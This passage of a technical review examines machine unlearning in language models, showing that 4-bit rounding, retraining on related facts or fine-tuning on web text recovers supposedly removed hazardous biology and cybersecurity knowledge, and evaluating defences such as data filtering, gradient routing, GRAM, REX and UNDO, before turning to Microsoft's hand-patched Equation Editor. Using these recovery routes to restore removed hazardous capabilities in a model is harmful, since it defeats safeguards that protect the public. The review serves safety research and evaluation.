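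But that percentage alone is a poor predictor of whether a removed behaviour comes back. At 8 bits, 99% of the weights still matched, yet Zhang and colleagues found that rounding to 8 bits barely affected unlearning. Practical software usually sets a separate rounding step for each small block of weights, which makes most steps finer than Mishra and Mehreen's. The few weights that differ may also account for much of the unlearning.

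### What the rounded models remembered

Zhang and colleagues discovered in 2024 that rounding an unlearned model's weights can bring back the knowledge it was meant to lose. They used MUSE, a benchmark in which a model learns and then unlearns a set of BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books. For the unlearning, they combined gradient ascent, or a gentler variant called negative preference optimization, with training that protects other text. On average, the models kept 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, but had 83% of it after their weights were rounded to 4 bits. GPTQ and AWQ, which round more carefully, gave similar results on the news articles.

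Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, put the rise at about 13% to 54% for the news articles. This isn't a new measurement, because the scores for the unlearned models are the same as those from 2024. Mishra and Mehreen reran one of the methods, and its score for reproducing the articles word for word rose from 0 to 24.4, compared with 0 to 25.0 in the 2024 paper.

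The scores are more informative than either pair of percentages. A higher score means closer agreement with the articles. The last row of this table averages the four unlearning methods that protect other text.

| Model | Word for word, full precision | Word for word, 4 bits | Questions, full precision | Questions, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 34.2 | 63.9 | 54.4 |
| Never trained on the articles to be forgotten | 20.8 | 18.5 | 33.1 | 36.0 |
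| Unlearned, average | 7.8 | 31.5 | 34.7 | 51.5 |

Wang and colleagues calculated their 13% and 54% by dividing the unlearned models' word-for-word scores by 58.4, the original model's score. This makes the recovery look partial, because rounding also harmed the original model. After rounding, the unlearned models scored 92% as high as the rounded original on the word-for-word test and 95% as high on questions. Before rounding, they had answered questions about as poorly as a model that never saw the articles.

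Rounding also improved the models' knowledge of the retained articles. With one version of gradient ascent, the score for this knowledge rose from 34.2 to 47.7. Rounding had undone the edit's side effects along with the edit itself, so someone who checked only general usefulness would have thought the rounded model was better.

### Unlearning that allows for rounding

Zhang and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, which is to make bigger changes. They raised the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each training step, but only for the parts of the network with the largest gradients on the unwanted text. They call this SURE. When added to one removal method, it cut the score for reproducing the Harry Potter books word for word after rounding to 4 bits from 75.6 to 16.4, close to the 13.6 of a rounded model that had never learned the books. But the score for retained knowledge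 fell from 51.3 to 35.5. With another method, the model's score on a test of general facts fell to zero even before rounding, so the larger changes caused the kind of side effect that small ones were meant to avoid.

Wang and colleagues plotted the unlearning loss around the edited weights and found a narrow valley, where the unwanted knowledge stays suppressed only if the weights hardly move. Their method rounds the most sensitive weights during unlearning, so the solution has to work despite the rounding. It also changes only layers that matter much more to the unwanted text than to the retained text.

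For the four protected methods on the news articles, this lowered the word-for-word score at 4 bits to between 21 and 23, compared with 18.5 for the model never trained on the articles. Question scores were 28 to 34, slightly below that model's 36.0. Retained-knowledge scores were 32 to 39, which is 8 to 15 points below that model's score after rounding. The balance was better than SURE's on three of the four methods, but the loss of retained knowledge was still substantial.

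Mishra and Mehreen's remedy, QUAIL, penalises the edited model if its output scores on unwanted text are too close to the original model's. Their results on the news articles show almost no benefit, although they conclude that QUAIL makes forgetting more robust. At 4 bits, the word-for-word score was 24.4 without the penalty and between 24.2 and 37.0 with it, depending on the settings. The original model scored 36.2. This may be because many tiny weight changes can add up to a large difference in output without any of them crossing a rounding boundary.

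### Separating recovery from new learning

If a removed fact returns after the weights are rounded, it must still have been in them, because rounding can't add facts. Retraining can, so a fact that returns after retraining is harder to interpret. Suppose a model is made to unlearn the year the World Health Organization was founded, then answers "1948" after training on a text that mentions 1948. It may have recovered the fact or just learned it again. Earlier tests measured how quickly a fact came back, but nobody knew what speed would prove that it had been there all along.

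Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, solved this by never retraining on the facts they tested. They define the answer to a question as removed if the edited weights would have been the same, apart from random variation in training, had the true answer been different. Mathematically, this means the weights and the answer have zero mutual information. The definition works only for answers that nobody could guess from general knowledge, such as whether an event happened in 1948 or 1949.

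Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, so they estimate it with an experiment:

1. Collect facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Split them into a training group T and a test group V, and unlearn both.
3. Retrain the model on T and ask it about V.

The date of one event doesn't reveal the date of an unrelated one, so a model retrained only on the facts in T can't learn the facts in V from them. If it then answers questions about V correctly, the answers must already have been in its weights. Retraining on T can bring them out because the unlearning suppressed both groups in the same way, and reversing this suppression for one group tends to reverse it for the other. Guo and colleagues used a similar split when they retrained models on half of the athletes whose facts had been edited.

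Deeb and Roger also had to show that V can't be inferred from T. They invented people with random birth years, then took a model that had never learned any of these years and trained it on some of them. Its best score on the others was 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Real facts can't be checked this directly, so they relied on choosing unrelated questions and filtering out overlaps.

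### How much came back

Deeb and Roger's main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three removal methods: gradient ascent with training on retained text, RMU, and training on wrong answers. The facts came from a list of twentieth-century events, MMLU and a filtered version of WMDP. They unlearned the facts as plain text and tested them as multiple-choice questions. They gave the original model and each unlearned model the same retraining, then divided the unlearned model's score on V by the original model's score. For facts learned in the original training, this ratio was at least 88% with every method.

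Guessing inflates this ratio a little. If the original model scores 64% on four-option questions, a model that retained none of the facts would score 25% by guessing, a ratio of 39%. A ratio of 88% corresponds to a score of about 56%, which is 80% of the way from guessing to the original score. Even after this correction, most of the knowledge remained.

On the historical events, Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until the model's accuracy on retained material fell to 25%, and the supposedly removed dates still came back. The training that protects other knowledge therefore didn't cause the dates to return. The result also shows that an edit can damage much of a model without removing its target from the weights.

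The result was different for the invented birthdays, which the model first had to learn by fine-tuning. After gradient ascent or training on wrong answers, retraining recovered less than 35%, close to what a model that had never seen the birthdays would score. After RMU, most of them were still recoverable. Facts added by fine-tuning may be easier to remove than facts from the original training, although the evidence comes from a single dataset. Many unlearning benchmarks, including MUSE, use material that the model first learns by fine-tuning, so good results on them may not carry over to hazardous knowledge, which a model usually picks up in its original training.

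Deeb and Roger checked whether the test could detect hidden facts by building a model that they knew contained some. They taught the model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining the model on other people's birthdays brought it back to 83%.

A failure to recover V is weaker evidence, because if an edit hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on T might not affect V at all. The method also applies poorly to skills such as writing code, which are hard to split into parts that don't help with one another.

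### Recovery through unrelated text

In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Cooper Stickland (2024) used RMU and LLMU, a method based on gradient ascent, to remove biology knowledge from Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They then trained the models on general web text.

| Model and method | Original accuracy in biology | After unlearning | After training on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, LLMU | 64.6% | 7.4% | 64.7% |
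| Zephyr, RMU | 64.6% | 9.7% | 59.9% |
| Llama 3, LLMU | 69.6% | 11.7% | 71.3% |
| Llama 3, RMU | 69.6% | 13.6% | 69.5% |

After the same treatment, the models scored about as well on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions as they had before unlearning. Web text may contain some biology, so this experiment doesn't rule out new learning as strictly as Deeb and Roger's does. But a short period of training on general text is very unlikely to teach a whole subject to exactly the level the model had before.

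After unlearning, the models scored 7% to 14%, although a model that had lost its knowledge of biology should get about 25% by guessing. They often gave no usable answer, but when they did answer, they were right 34% to 57% of the time. A score well below chance suggests that the edit has disrupted the model's ability to answer, and is weak evidence of what the model still knows.

Recovery after training on general text is more worrying for an operator than Deeb and Roger's result, because a customer might do such training for an ordinary reason. Deeb and Roger's retraining requires someone who has a list of some of the removed facts and wants the rest. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) cites other examples of accidental recovery. In one, after training on questions about different authors, a model regained facts it had unlearned about some fictional authors. The questions resembled the removed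 material only in sentence structure.

### Methods built to resist recovery

Some newer methods aim to make the edit withstand later retraining. In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran hundreds of small experiments on different ways of unlearning. Nearly all of them made the model bad at the unwanted task, but retraining typically restored the ability at once. They combined the few components that helped.

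One component trains a copy of the model on the unwanted text and uses the copy to calculate changes to the original model. Sondej and colleagues suspect that ordinary unlearning leaves the unwanted mechanism dormant. A dormant mechanism has little effect on the output, so the gradient can't identify it and training stops removing it. Training the copy reactivates the mechanism so that the gradient can identify it.

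To limit side effects, the program also changes a weight only if the change that would remove the unwanted ability has the same sign as the change that would improve performance on retained text. Gradient ascent has no such rule, so changes that harm this performance can outweigh those that help it. With the rule, a small enough step can't make the retained text harder to predict on average, though particular passages can still become harder to predict.

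Sondej and colleagues report that MUDMAN did 40% better than TAR, an earlier method built for the same purpose, at removing Python coding or knowledge of biology. They had simplified TAR for the comparison, and their largest model had only a billion weights. They judged success by retraining on the unwanted material itself and didn't use Deeb and Roger's split. The result shows that MUDMAN makes relearning harder, but not that the information is gone.

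### Moving the edit to directions that retraining neglects

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, did use the split. They looked at how activations vary across the unwanted text and found that a few directions account for most of the variation, while many others each account for a little of the rest. Standard unlearning mostly changes the activations along those few directions, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change. It reversed much less of the change along the other directions.

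Their theory treats the network as approximately linear. If σ² is the variance along a direction and T is the amount of retraining, the share of the edit that retraining reverses is about

1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where c is a constant. Suppose there has been enough retraining for cσ²T to reach 3 in a large direction. The reversed share is then 95%. In a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it is only 3%, and reaching 95% there would take a hundred times as much retraining. Their method, MCU, therefore removes the large directions from the activations before it calculates the unlearning loss, which pushes the edit into the small ones.

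The table shows accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining on the other facts. All the models started as Llama-3.1-8B. "CIR" is a 2025 method that removes the large directions from the gradient, used here with a loss that pushes the outputs of feed-forward blocks away from their original direction.

| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology | Dates of events | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
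| Original model, no retraining | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| RMU | 54.6% | 49.8% | 64.3% | 45.5–56.8% |
| CIR | 37.2% | 29.7% | 39.4% | 64.6–65.0% |
| CIR with MCU | 31.6% | 26.4% | 30.9% | 63.8–64.7% |

This is a large improvement on the 2024 results. If 25% accuracy, the score expected from guessing, counts as no knowledge, retraining recovered about 91% of the original cybersecurity knowledge after RMU and about 20% after the combined method. The combined method left almost no biology knowledge that the test could detect, and it damaged general knowledge far less than RMU did. Xiao and colleagues saw similar gains from adding MCU to CIR on Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B.

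But most of the improvement came from CIR. Adding MCU to RMU alone lowered the cybersecurity score only from 54.6% to 53.9%. The number of large directions removed can also matter. In the biology test, 36.7% of the held-out answers were right after retraining when the researchers removed two, compared with 24.3% when they removed four. By their formula, the protection also depends on how much retraining someone is willing to do. Deeb and Roger's test of RepNoise, an earlier method designed to resist retraining, is a reason for caution. They tried a wider range of training settings than usual and recovered as much as they got by training the original model.

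A removal that survives retraining may not survive rounding. Xiao and colleagues didn't test MCU on rounded models and list this as future work. They did try sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for a wide, flat valley in the loss, but it helped against retraining only in some cases. Wang and colleagues use a similar approach to protect against rounding. An operator who expects customers to round a model and then fine-tune it would have to test both changes, in that order.

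A model can also pass a retraining test because it has become hard to train on anything. *Not All Change Is Damage* reports versions of its method that resisted relearning about equally well but differed substantially in how well they could learn new tasks. MMLU doesn't detect a reduced ability to learn, because it tests what a model already knows. An editor can check for it by fine-tuning the edited model and the original on the same harmless task and comparing how much each learns.

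## Models built so that a capability can be cut out or never learned

Retraining can restore unlearned knowledge if the edit left it in the weights. A model never trained on the relevant text has no such knowledge to restore, so it provides a benchmark for editing. An edited model should contain as little knowledge of the subject as this one does, and should need as much training to learn it. Some researchers have built such models by filtering the training data. Others have tried to match them with fewer resources by confining a capability to a part of the network that a developer can delete.

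### Filtering the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) trained language models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on data that included text related to biological weapons and some on data that had been filtered to remove it. To find that text with little computation, they used a language model to extract key terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's collection of hazardous biology. A program then searched all the training text for these terms, and 91.58% of the documents in the main training set contained too few of them to need further checks. A small classifier could examine the remaining documents and return the harmless ones to the training set.

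The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more of the terms, which removed 8.42% of the main training set. A milder version used the classifier for the last 50 billion of the 550 billion training tokens. The classifier needed 0.83% as much computing as the training. Filtering therefore adds little computing for a developer who is about to train a model, but the owner of a finished model would have to repeat the whole training.

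The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests unrelated to biology. On hazardous biology, they scored no better than guessing when the test rated each possible answer separately. They did better when the test showed all the options together, partly because WMDP's multiple-choice questions contain clues. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, so a model can score well above 25% without using any biology. O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone.

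They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology text. The models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by existing methods. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't raise their biology scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, an unlearning method that, like RMU, redirects a model's activations on hazardous text.

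A filtered model can still learn the subject from new text, and no removal method can prevent this. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two graphics cards, so computing power is a small obstacle. Getting suitable text may be harder. WMDP's texts and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, although they are only a fairly harmless stand-in for real weapons knowledge.

### What filtering leaves open

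A filtered model can still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology abstracts, and the filtered models did well when each question came with the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplying the abstracts.

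Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data with toxic text filtered out, and found that they weren't consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour than unfiltered models. The researchers suggest this is because a model learns a precise scientific fact from a few documents, but needs no special knowledge to be rude or agree to a harmful request.

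When the researchers tried to replace the missing facts with false ones by adding altered biology documents to the last part of training, the models were at best slightly slower to learn the real material. Fine-tuning on the altered documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because text that merely sounded like biology helped them exploit clues in the test.

### Training one part of the network to be deleted

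A developer may want some users, such as vaccine researchers, to have a capability that the public version lacks. With filtering, each version needs its own training run. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that instead controls which weights can learn from which text. The program applies a mask, usually made of ones and zeros, to the gradients. A zero blocks an update without changing what the network computes for that text. If hazardous text can update only one part of the network, the developer can delete that part after training.

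Suppose a network's output is the sum of two weights, a and b, and training on general text has set a to 4 and left b at 0. The network is then trained on a hazardous example whose target output is 10. Ordinary training raises both weights equally, to 7 and 3, so deleting b still leaves an output of 7. If training on the example can change only b, the weights become 4 and 6, and deleting b returns the output to 4.

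Now suppose a similar hazardous example arrives without a label. If both weights are active, the output is already 10, so there is no error to correct and weight a stays at 4. If a filter missed the same example, a model with no weight b would train on it, and weight a would rise to 10. Researchers call this absorption, because the part meant for deletion also takes up unlabelled material.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced a variant called selective gradient masking. The original method blocks gradients as they pass through the activations of some layers. The variant blocks updates to particular weights, which does less harm to other knowledge and can, in every layer, keep the unwanted text from affecting the remaining weights.

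They tested selective gradient masking by training a model on Wikipedia and removing its knowledge of biology. They compared it with two models trained on filtered data. One filter removed only biology articles, and a stricter one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the earth sciences. When the models were equally good at predicting other text, the one with selective gradient masking was worse at predicting biology than either filtered model. Articles on other subjects also contain some biology, which the filters left in but absorption may have drawn into the deleted weights.

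### One model with several removable modules

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds one small module per subject to each feed-forward block. The block's output is the sum of its main part and whichever modules are switched on.

For general text, training updates the main part and the other shared weights. It sometimes also switches on a random module, so that the model learns to work with or without it. For virology text, training always updates the virology module but updates the shared weights only some of the time (for half of the batches in the main experiment). Because the shared weights also learn directly from virology text, deleting the module can't guarantee that all of this learning is gone.

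Roland and colleagues measured removal with a compute ratio. If a model predicts virology papers as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training, the ratio is 0.60. They first trained models with 26 million weights on children's stories, treating four topics as removable. In this table, a good method has high ratios in the first two numeric columns and low ratios in the last two.

| Method | General stories | Topics to keep | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
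|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtered model with LoRA additions | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Even the filtered models reached 0.78 on topics they had never seen, because all the stories share much of their language. MaxEnt edits a finished model to make its predictions on unwanted text as uncertain as possible. A little retraining almost completely undid this edit, while GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering.

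The next models had 800 million weights and trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus 160 million tokens on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM again came close to five separately filtered models in both removal and general ability, using the computation of one training run. To test whether the removal lasted, Roland and colleagues retrained the models on about half a million tokens from each removed subject. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did, but O'Brien and colleagues had used hundreds of times as much text in their test.

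GRAM's advantage over filtering was clearest when only half of the training text had labels. The average ratio for removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. Absorption would explain this, though Roland and colleagues haven't tested that explanation directly. The result matters in practice because nobody can label billions of documents perfectly.

When the labels were complete, a simpler method did nearly as well as GRAM. Roland and colleagues trained a model on filtered text, froze it and trained a separate LoRA adapter for each subject. Deleting an adapter restores the filtered model exactly, which is a stronger guarantee than GRAM's. But the adapters interfered with one another when several were active. GRAM's four modules didn't interfere, so they can be combined into 16 versions of the model.

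Larger models separated the subjects better. With both filtering and GRAM, models without a subject fell further behind ordinary ones on that subject as size increased from 50 million to 5 billion weights. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model's progress on virology papers comes mostly from learning general language, while a large model also learns facts that only those papers contain. They ran the two largest sizes only once each and measured how well the models predicted text, not what they could do. They didn't test whether the separation lasts through later training, such as training to follow instructions.

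### Moving knowledge in a finished model

Gradient routing, selective gradient masking and GRAM have to be part of the original training. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to create a removable part in models that had already learned the hazardous material. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small feed-forward networks called experts. A router scores the experts for each token, and only the highest-scoring ones process it. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of the three models they tested, the router chooses eight of 256 experts in each layer for each token.

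REX has five steps:

1. In each layer, find the eight experts that the router uses much more often for hazardous text than for general text. Add a copy of each, and weaken the originals by multiplying their weights by a number between 0.3 and 0.7.
2. Continue training on both kinds of text. Hazardous text can change only the new experts, and general text only the old ones. The new experts are switched off for general text, and extra penalties teach the router to send them mainly hazardous text.
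3. Delete the new experts.
4. Use RMU to scramble the remaining model's activations on hazardous text.
5. Put the new experts back, fine-tune the whole model for ordinary use, and delete them again before release.

In the biology experiment on Qwen3.5, the copied experts didn't change during the second step while the originals lost their hazardous knowledge, so "moving" the knowledge is a loose description.

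A control experiment on another model, Intern-S2, supports the claim that the new experts matter. Deleting them lowered its WMDP biology score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while deleting the same number of randomly chosen old experts left the score at 78.9% on average. Both deletions had about the same effect on MMLU. Adding the new experts back to Qwen3.5 after the RMU cleanup raised its biology score from 32.4% to 80.8%, so the developer could still give authorized users nearly the full capability.

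### What deletion removed and what the cleanup hid

Jin and colleagues fine-tuned REX and nine unlearning baselines on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions with life-science material removed. On Qwen3.5, REX's biology score rose from 32.4% to 42.8%. The score of the best baseline, RMU applied to the original model, rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%.

The 42.8% figure applies when a developer fine-tunes the model with the removable experts attached and then deletes them. The public would have only the model with those experts already removed. Jin and colleagues also tested that case, and the result was much worse. The table shows WMDP biology scores.

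| Version of the model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| New experts deleted, then RMU cleanup | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| Fine-tuned with new experts attached, then cut | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| Cut model fine-tuned directly | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| Same RMU cleanup without deletion, then fine-tuned | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |

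Deletion alone left Qwen3.5 with about two thirds of its original margin over random guessing. The cleanup hid most of what remained, but fine-tuning the cut model brought the score back to almost exactly its level before the cleanup. The same happened with Intern-S2. In both models, fine-tuning seems to have undone the cleanup but not the deletion. In Gemma 4, it undid only part of the cleanup. A user who fine-tunes a model released this way would therefore recover much of the hazardous biology knowledge, though less than if the developer had used RMU alone.

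Fine-tuning with the experts attached works better because the router sends related text to them, and they absorb many of the changes that would otherwise restore the knowledge. The developer then deletes those changes along with the experts. This protects only against the developer's own fine-tuning.

The remaining score, 42.8%, is harder to interpret. It is 18 points above guessing but below the 46% that O'Brien and colleagues got by always choosing the longest answer. Fine-tuning may have restored some knowledge of biology, or only the model's ability to use clues in the answer options. Questions without those clues would help show which. But such clues can't easily explain the cut model's 63.0% or Intern-S2's 55.0%.

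Jin and colleagues report no attempt to retrain the cut models on hazardous text, so their test is easier to pass than O'Brien and colleagues' or Deeb and Roger's. REX did better on cybersecurity. The original Qwen3.5 scored 57.6%, and the cut model scored 28.2%. Fine-tuning with the experts attached lowered the cut model's score to 27.3%, while fine-tuning it directly raised the score to 35.9%.

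REX also damaged nearby knowledge more than RMU did. Qwen3.5's MMLU score fell from 82.4% in the original model to 77.2% with REX, but stayed at 82.4% with the RMU baseline. In the ten biology and health subjects, REX lowered the score from 86.9% to 66.9%, while the other subjects lost less than 3 points on average. The paper's summary gives a smaller change in the overall score, less than 3 points, because it compares the edited model with and without its new experts.

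### Copying an unlearned model into fresh weights

Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the next-token probabilities of another, the teacher. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used it to test whether a model can retain a capability while behaving as if it had never learned it. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs on both languages, until the outputs were almost identical. They gave the same training to a student that started from random weights.

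When Lee and colleagues then trained all three models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster than the other two. The student that had started from random weights learned Korean about as slowly as its English-only teacher. An experiment with multiplication and division gave the same result. Two models can therefore pass the same removal tests even though only one has lost the capability.

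To make unlearning last, Lee and colleagues edited a model with an ordinary unlearning method, then trained a student model with random initial weights to copy the edited model's predictions. The student's training data still included Korean text, but the student learned to match the edited model's uninformative predictions rather than to predict the text itself. In some tests, these students resisted relearning almost as well as models trained on filtered data.

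The teacher's quality matters because the student also copies its mistakes. After MaxEnt, the arithmetic teacher could solve 80% of addition and subtraction problems and 1.3% of multiplication and division problems. After RMU, it could solve 62% and 6.8%. The student taught by the RMU model was less resistant to relearning than the one taught by the MaxEnt model, but more resistant than the RMU model itself.

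Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the edited model and repairing it by distillation. Their method, UNDO, replaces the edited weights W with

(1 − α)W + αβN

where N is random noise and β sets its size. If α is 0, the weights don't change. If α and β are both 1, the edited weights are gone and the student starts from noise. Higher values of α made the removal more durable but required more training to repair the model. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as durable as filtering and took 60% to 80% of the computing needed to retrain from scratch.

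It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, but this saves little if labelling is as cheap as O'Brien and colleagues found. Training is still the main cost. Someone who wants to correct one flaw in a large model would gain little from a method that costs more than half as much as building the model again.

Lee and colleagues got weaker results when they applied UNDO to a realistic model, Gemma-2-2B, and repaired it with 300 million tokens, 0.015% of the amount used in its original training. With α at 0.25, removal of WMDP knowledge became more durable, but the MMLU score fell from 55% to 49%. With α at 0.6, the value used in the small experiments, the MMLU score fell to 25%, the score expected from guessing. Other methods offered a similar balance between durability and general knowledge. Lee and colleagues blame the short repair, a plausible but untested explanation.

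The method makes most sense for a company that already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one. Unlearning the hazardous material before distilling makes the removal more durable and adds little cost.

### Comparison with removing a module from a program

Once someone deletes a plug-in's code from a program, the program can no longer run it. Deleting an expert or a GRAM module from a model also removes its weights permanently, and rounding the remaining weights can't restore them. In both cases, something else in the file may still do the same job.

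Debloating worked best on library functions that no path in the program could reach. Similarly, deleting experts leaves a model's output on a text unchanged if the router would not have sent any token of that text to them in any layer. A developer can check this for each text in a test set, but can't confirm it for all possible texts by reading the weights. In the worst case Jin and colleagues report, the new experts received 20.2% of the router's weighting on general text, so deleting them could also affect harmless answers. The RMU cleanup can change the output even on text that uses none of the deleted experts, because it changes weights that general text uses.

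Programmers choose what goes into a module and can trace which other code depends on it. In a network, the boundary around a capability depends on how someone labelled the training text and how well training kept the subjects apart. The labels may be wrong. Roland and colleagues point out that the subjects may also overlap too much to separate cleanly.

A missing part also affects a network differently from a program. A well-designed program would report an error, but a network without one of its modules adds up the outputs of the rest and may give a fluent wrong answer. A network may also be able to do without the missing part by using information in its input, which a program without its image decoder can't do to open a picture. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could answer questions about hazardous biology when given the right abstract to read.

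## What deployed edits have done

Companies seldom publish before-and-after comparisons of the systems they edit. Most of what outsiders know about edits in real use comes from a few well-documented cases, surveys of fixes in open-source projects, and counts of attacks. The fullest account of a program patched without recompiling concerns Equation Editor, a component of Microsoft Office.

### A repair to a 17-year-old program

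Equation Editor, developed by an outside company, Design Science, let people write formulas in Word and other Microsoft Office programs. The copy in use in 2017 dated from 9 November 2000. In 2017 the security company Embedi reported that the program copied font names out of documents without checking their length, so a long enough name would overwrite neighbouring memory, a fault called a buffer overflow. Microsoft released a repaired version that November.

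Kolsek (2017), in *Did Microsoft Just Manually Patch Their Equation Editor Executable?*, compared the old and new versions of the executable. Microsoft had changed five functions, yet every function was still at its old address. A compiler would be very unlikely to keep those addresses when the lengths of several functions had changed, so Kolsek concluded that someone had overwritten the machine code by hand. Microsoft declined to comment, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Manually Patched Office Component*. Kolsek's company, 0patch, sells binary patches and had a commercial reason to publicise the case, but anyone with the two files can repeat his comparison.

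Nobody outside Microsoft knows why it didn't recompile the program. It may have lost the source code, though one reader commented under Kolsek's post that Office 2007 came with a copy built in 2005, which would mean someone still had the source then. Another reader, who claimed to have made many such patches as a Microsoft engineer, wrote that the main obstacle with old programs is recreating their full set of tests. If so, a small edit to the binary can be the cautious choice even for a company that has the source, because it leaves less to test.

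### How the patcher made room for length checks

The most heavily edited function copied text one character at a time until the text ended. The new version also stops when the destination is full. This check requires the destination's size, so the patcher changed the two places in the program that call the function to supply the size as an extra value. If the patcher had missed either one, the function would have read some unrelated value as the size when called from there.

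Each caller needed one five-byte instruction to supply the size, and the patcher had to fit it in without moving anything else in the file. The patcher found the space in a different way for each caller.

| Addition | Where the space came from |
|---|---|
| Size limit in the copying function | The patcher rewrote the function more compactly and had 14 bytes left over |
| First caller supplies its size, 256 bytes | A temporary value went into a processor register instead of memory, which takes shorter instructions |
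| Second caller supplies its size, 500 bytes | The old code contained a five-byte jump that it didn't need |
| Six length checks in two other functions | The program now copies memory one byte at a time instead of four |

The unneeded jump suggested to Kolsek that someone had already shortened that piece of code by hand years earlier.

The trick in the last row works because compilers usually generate code that copies a block of memory in two stages, first four bytes at a time and then one byte at a time for whatever remains. Copying everything one byte at a time is slightly slower but needs fewer instructions. The patcher used the freed space for a check that reduces any length above 32 to 32, and for code that marks the end of the copied text.

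Even specialists who had both files found it hard to say which change had fixed the reported flaw. Kolsek first thought the six checks guarded against other attacks. After Embedi published its demonstration, he found that one of the six blocked it, and he corrected his post. But 0patch's *The Bug That Killed Equation Editor* (2018) credits the 256-byte limit instead.

The patcher also switched on a setting that makes Windows load the program at unpredictable addresses. This makes the remaining flaws harder to exploit but doesn't remove them.

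### The same fault in another function

Shortly before Embedi published its demonstration, 0patch's researchers had made a test document whose overlong font name crashed Equation Editor. The document still crashed the program after they installed Microsoft's update. The update cut the name to 256 bytes, but another function then copied the result into a 32-byte buffer. The researchers then showed that an attacker could exploit this fault despite the unpredictable addresses.

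The missing check was logically the same as those Microsoft had added elsewhere. 0patch wrote the check and sent it to Microsoft on 24 November, ten days after Microsoft released the update. Microsoft received seven reports of this fault in all.

Microsoft's patch blocked the attack Embedi had reported, and 0patch doesn't describe any way around the added checks. But the patch still left users exposed to documents with overlong font names, which a test using only Embedi's document would have missed. This is a simple generalization failure, since the program made the same mistake in several places and the patcher corrected most but not all of them.

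### Removing the whole program

After Microsoft patched Equation Editor, people reported eight more vulnerabilities in it, according to *Micropatching Brings The Abandoned Equation Editor Back To Life* (Kolsek, 2018). Microsoft removed the program from Office on 9 January 2018, eight weeks after releasing the patch. Microsoft's *Error when editing an equation in Office* gives security issues with the program's implementation as the reason. Kolsek adds that each further manual patch might have needed its own clever way of finding space, which would have been slow and expensive.

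Eight flaws in eight weeks is a poor measure of how unsafe the program was compared with others, because few people had looked for flaws in it before Embedi showed that a document could reach them, and Kolsek thinks the eight were probably the easy ones to find. The patch could do little about these flaws because it left nearly all of the program's code unchanged. People who write patches normally want to change as little as possible, but in a component with many similar mistakes, this leaves most of them in place.

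Deleting the program removed all its flaws, including any that nobody had found, but also a feature that people used. Old formulas still appear in documents, but according to Microsoft's *Equation Editor*, users can edit them only with MathType, a separate program that cost $97 in 2018. The equation editor now built into Office can't open them.

The deletion may have made some people less safe. Kolsek mentions one user who went back to Office 2000, which had received no security updates since 2009, and another who warned that people who needed the program might refuse all later Office updates. 0patch published instructions for restoring the program, along with its own patches. Its software applies the patches in memory each time the program starts, so they don't have to fit into the existing file. One user who had restored the program later found that it had stopped working, apparently because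 an Office update had replaced it with an empty file.

### How often ordinary fixes go wrong

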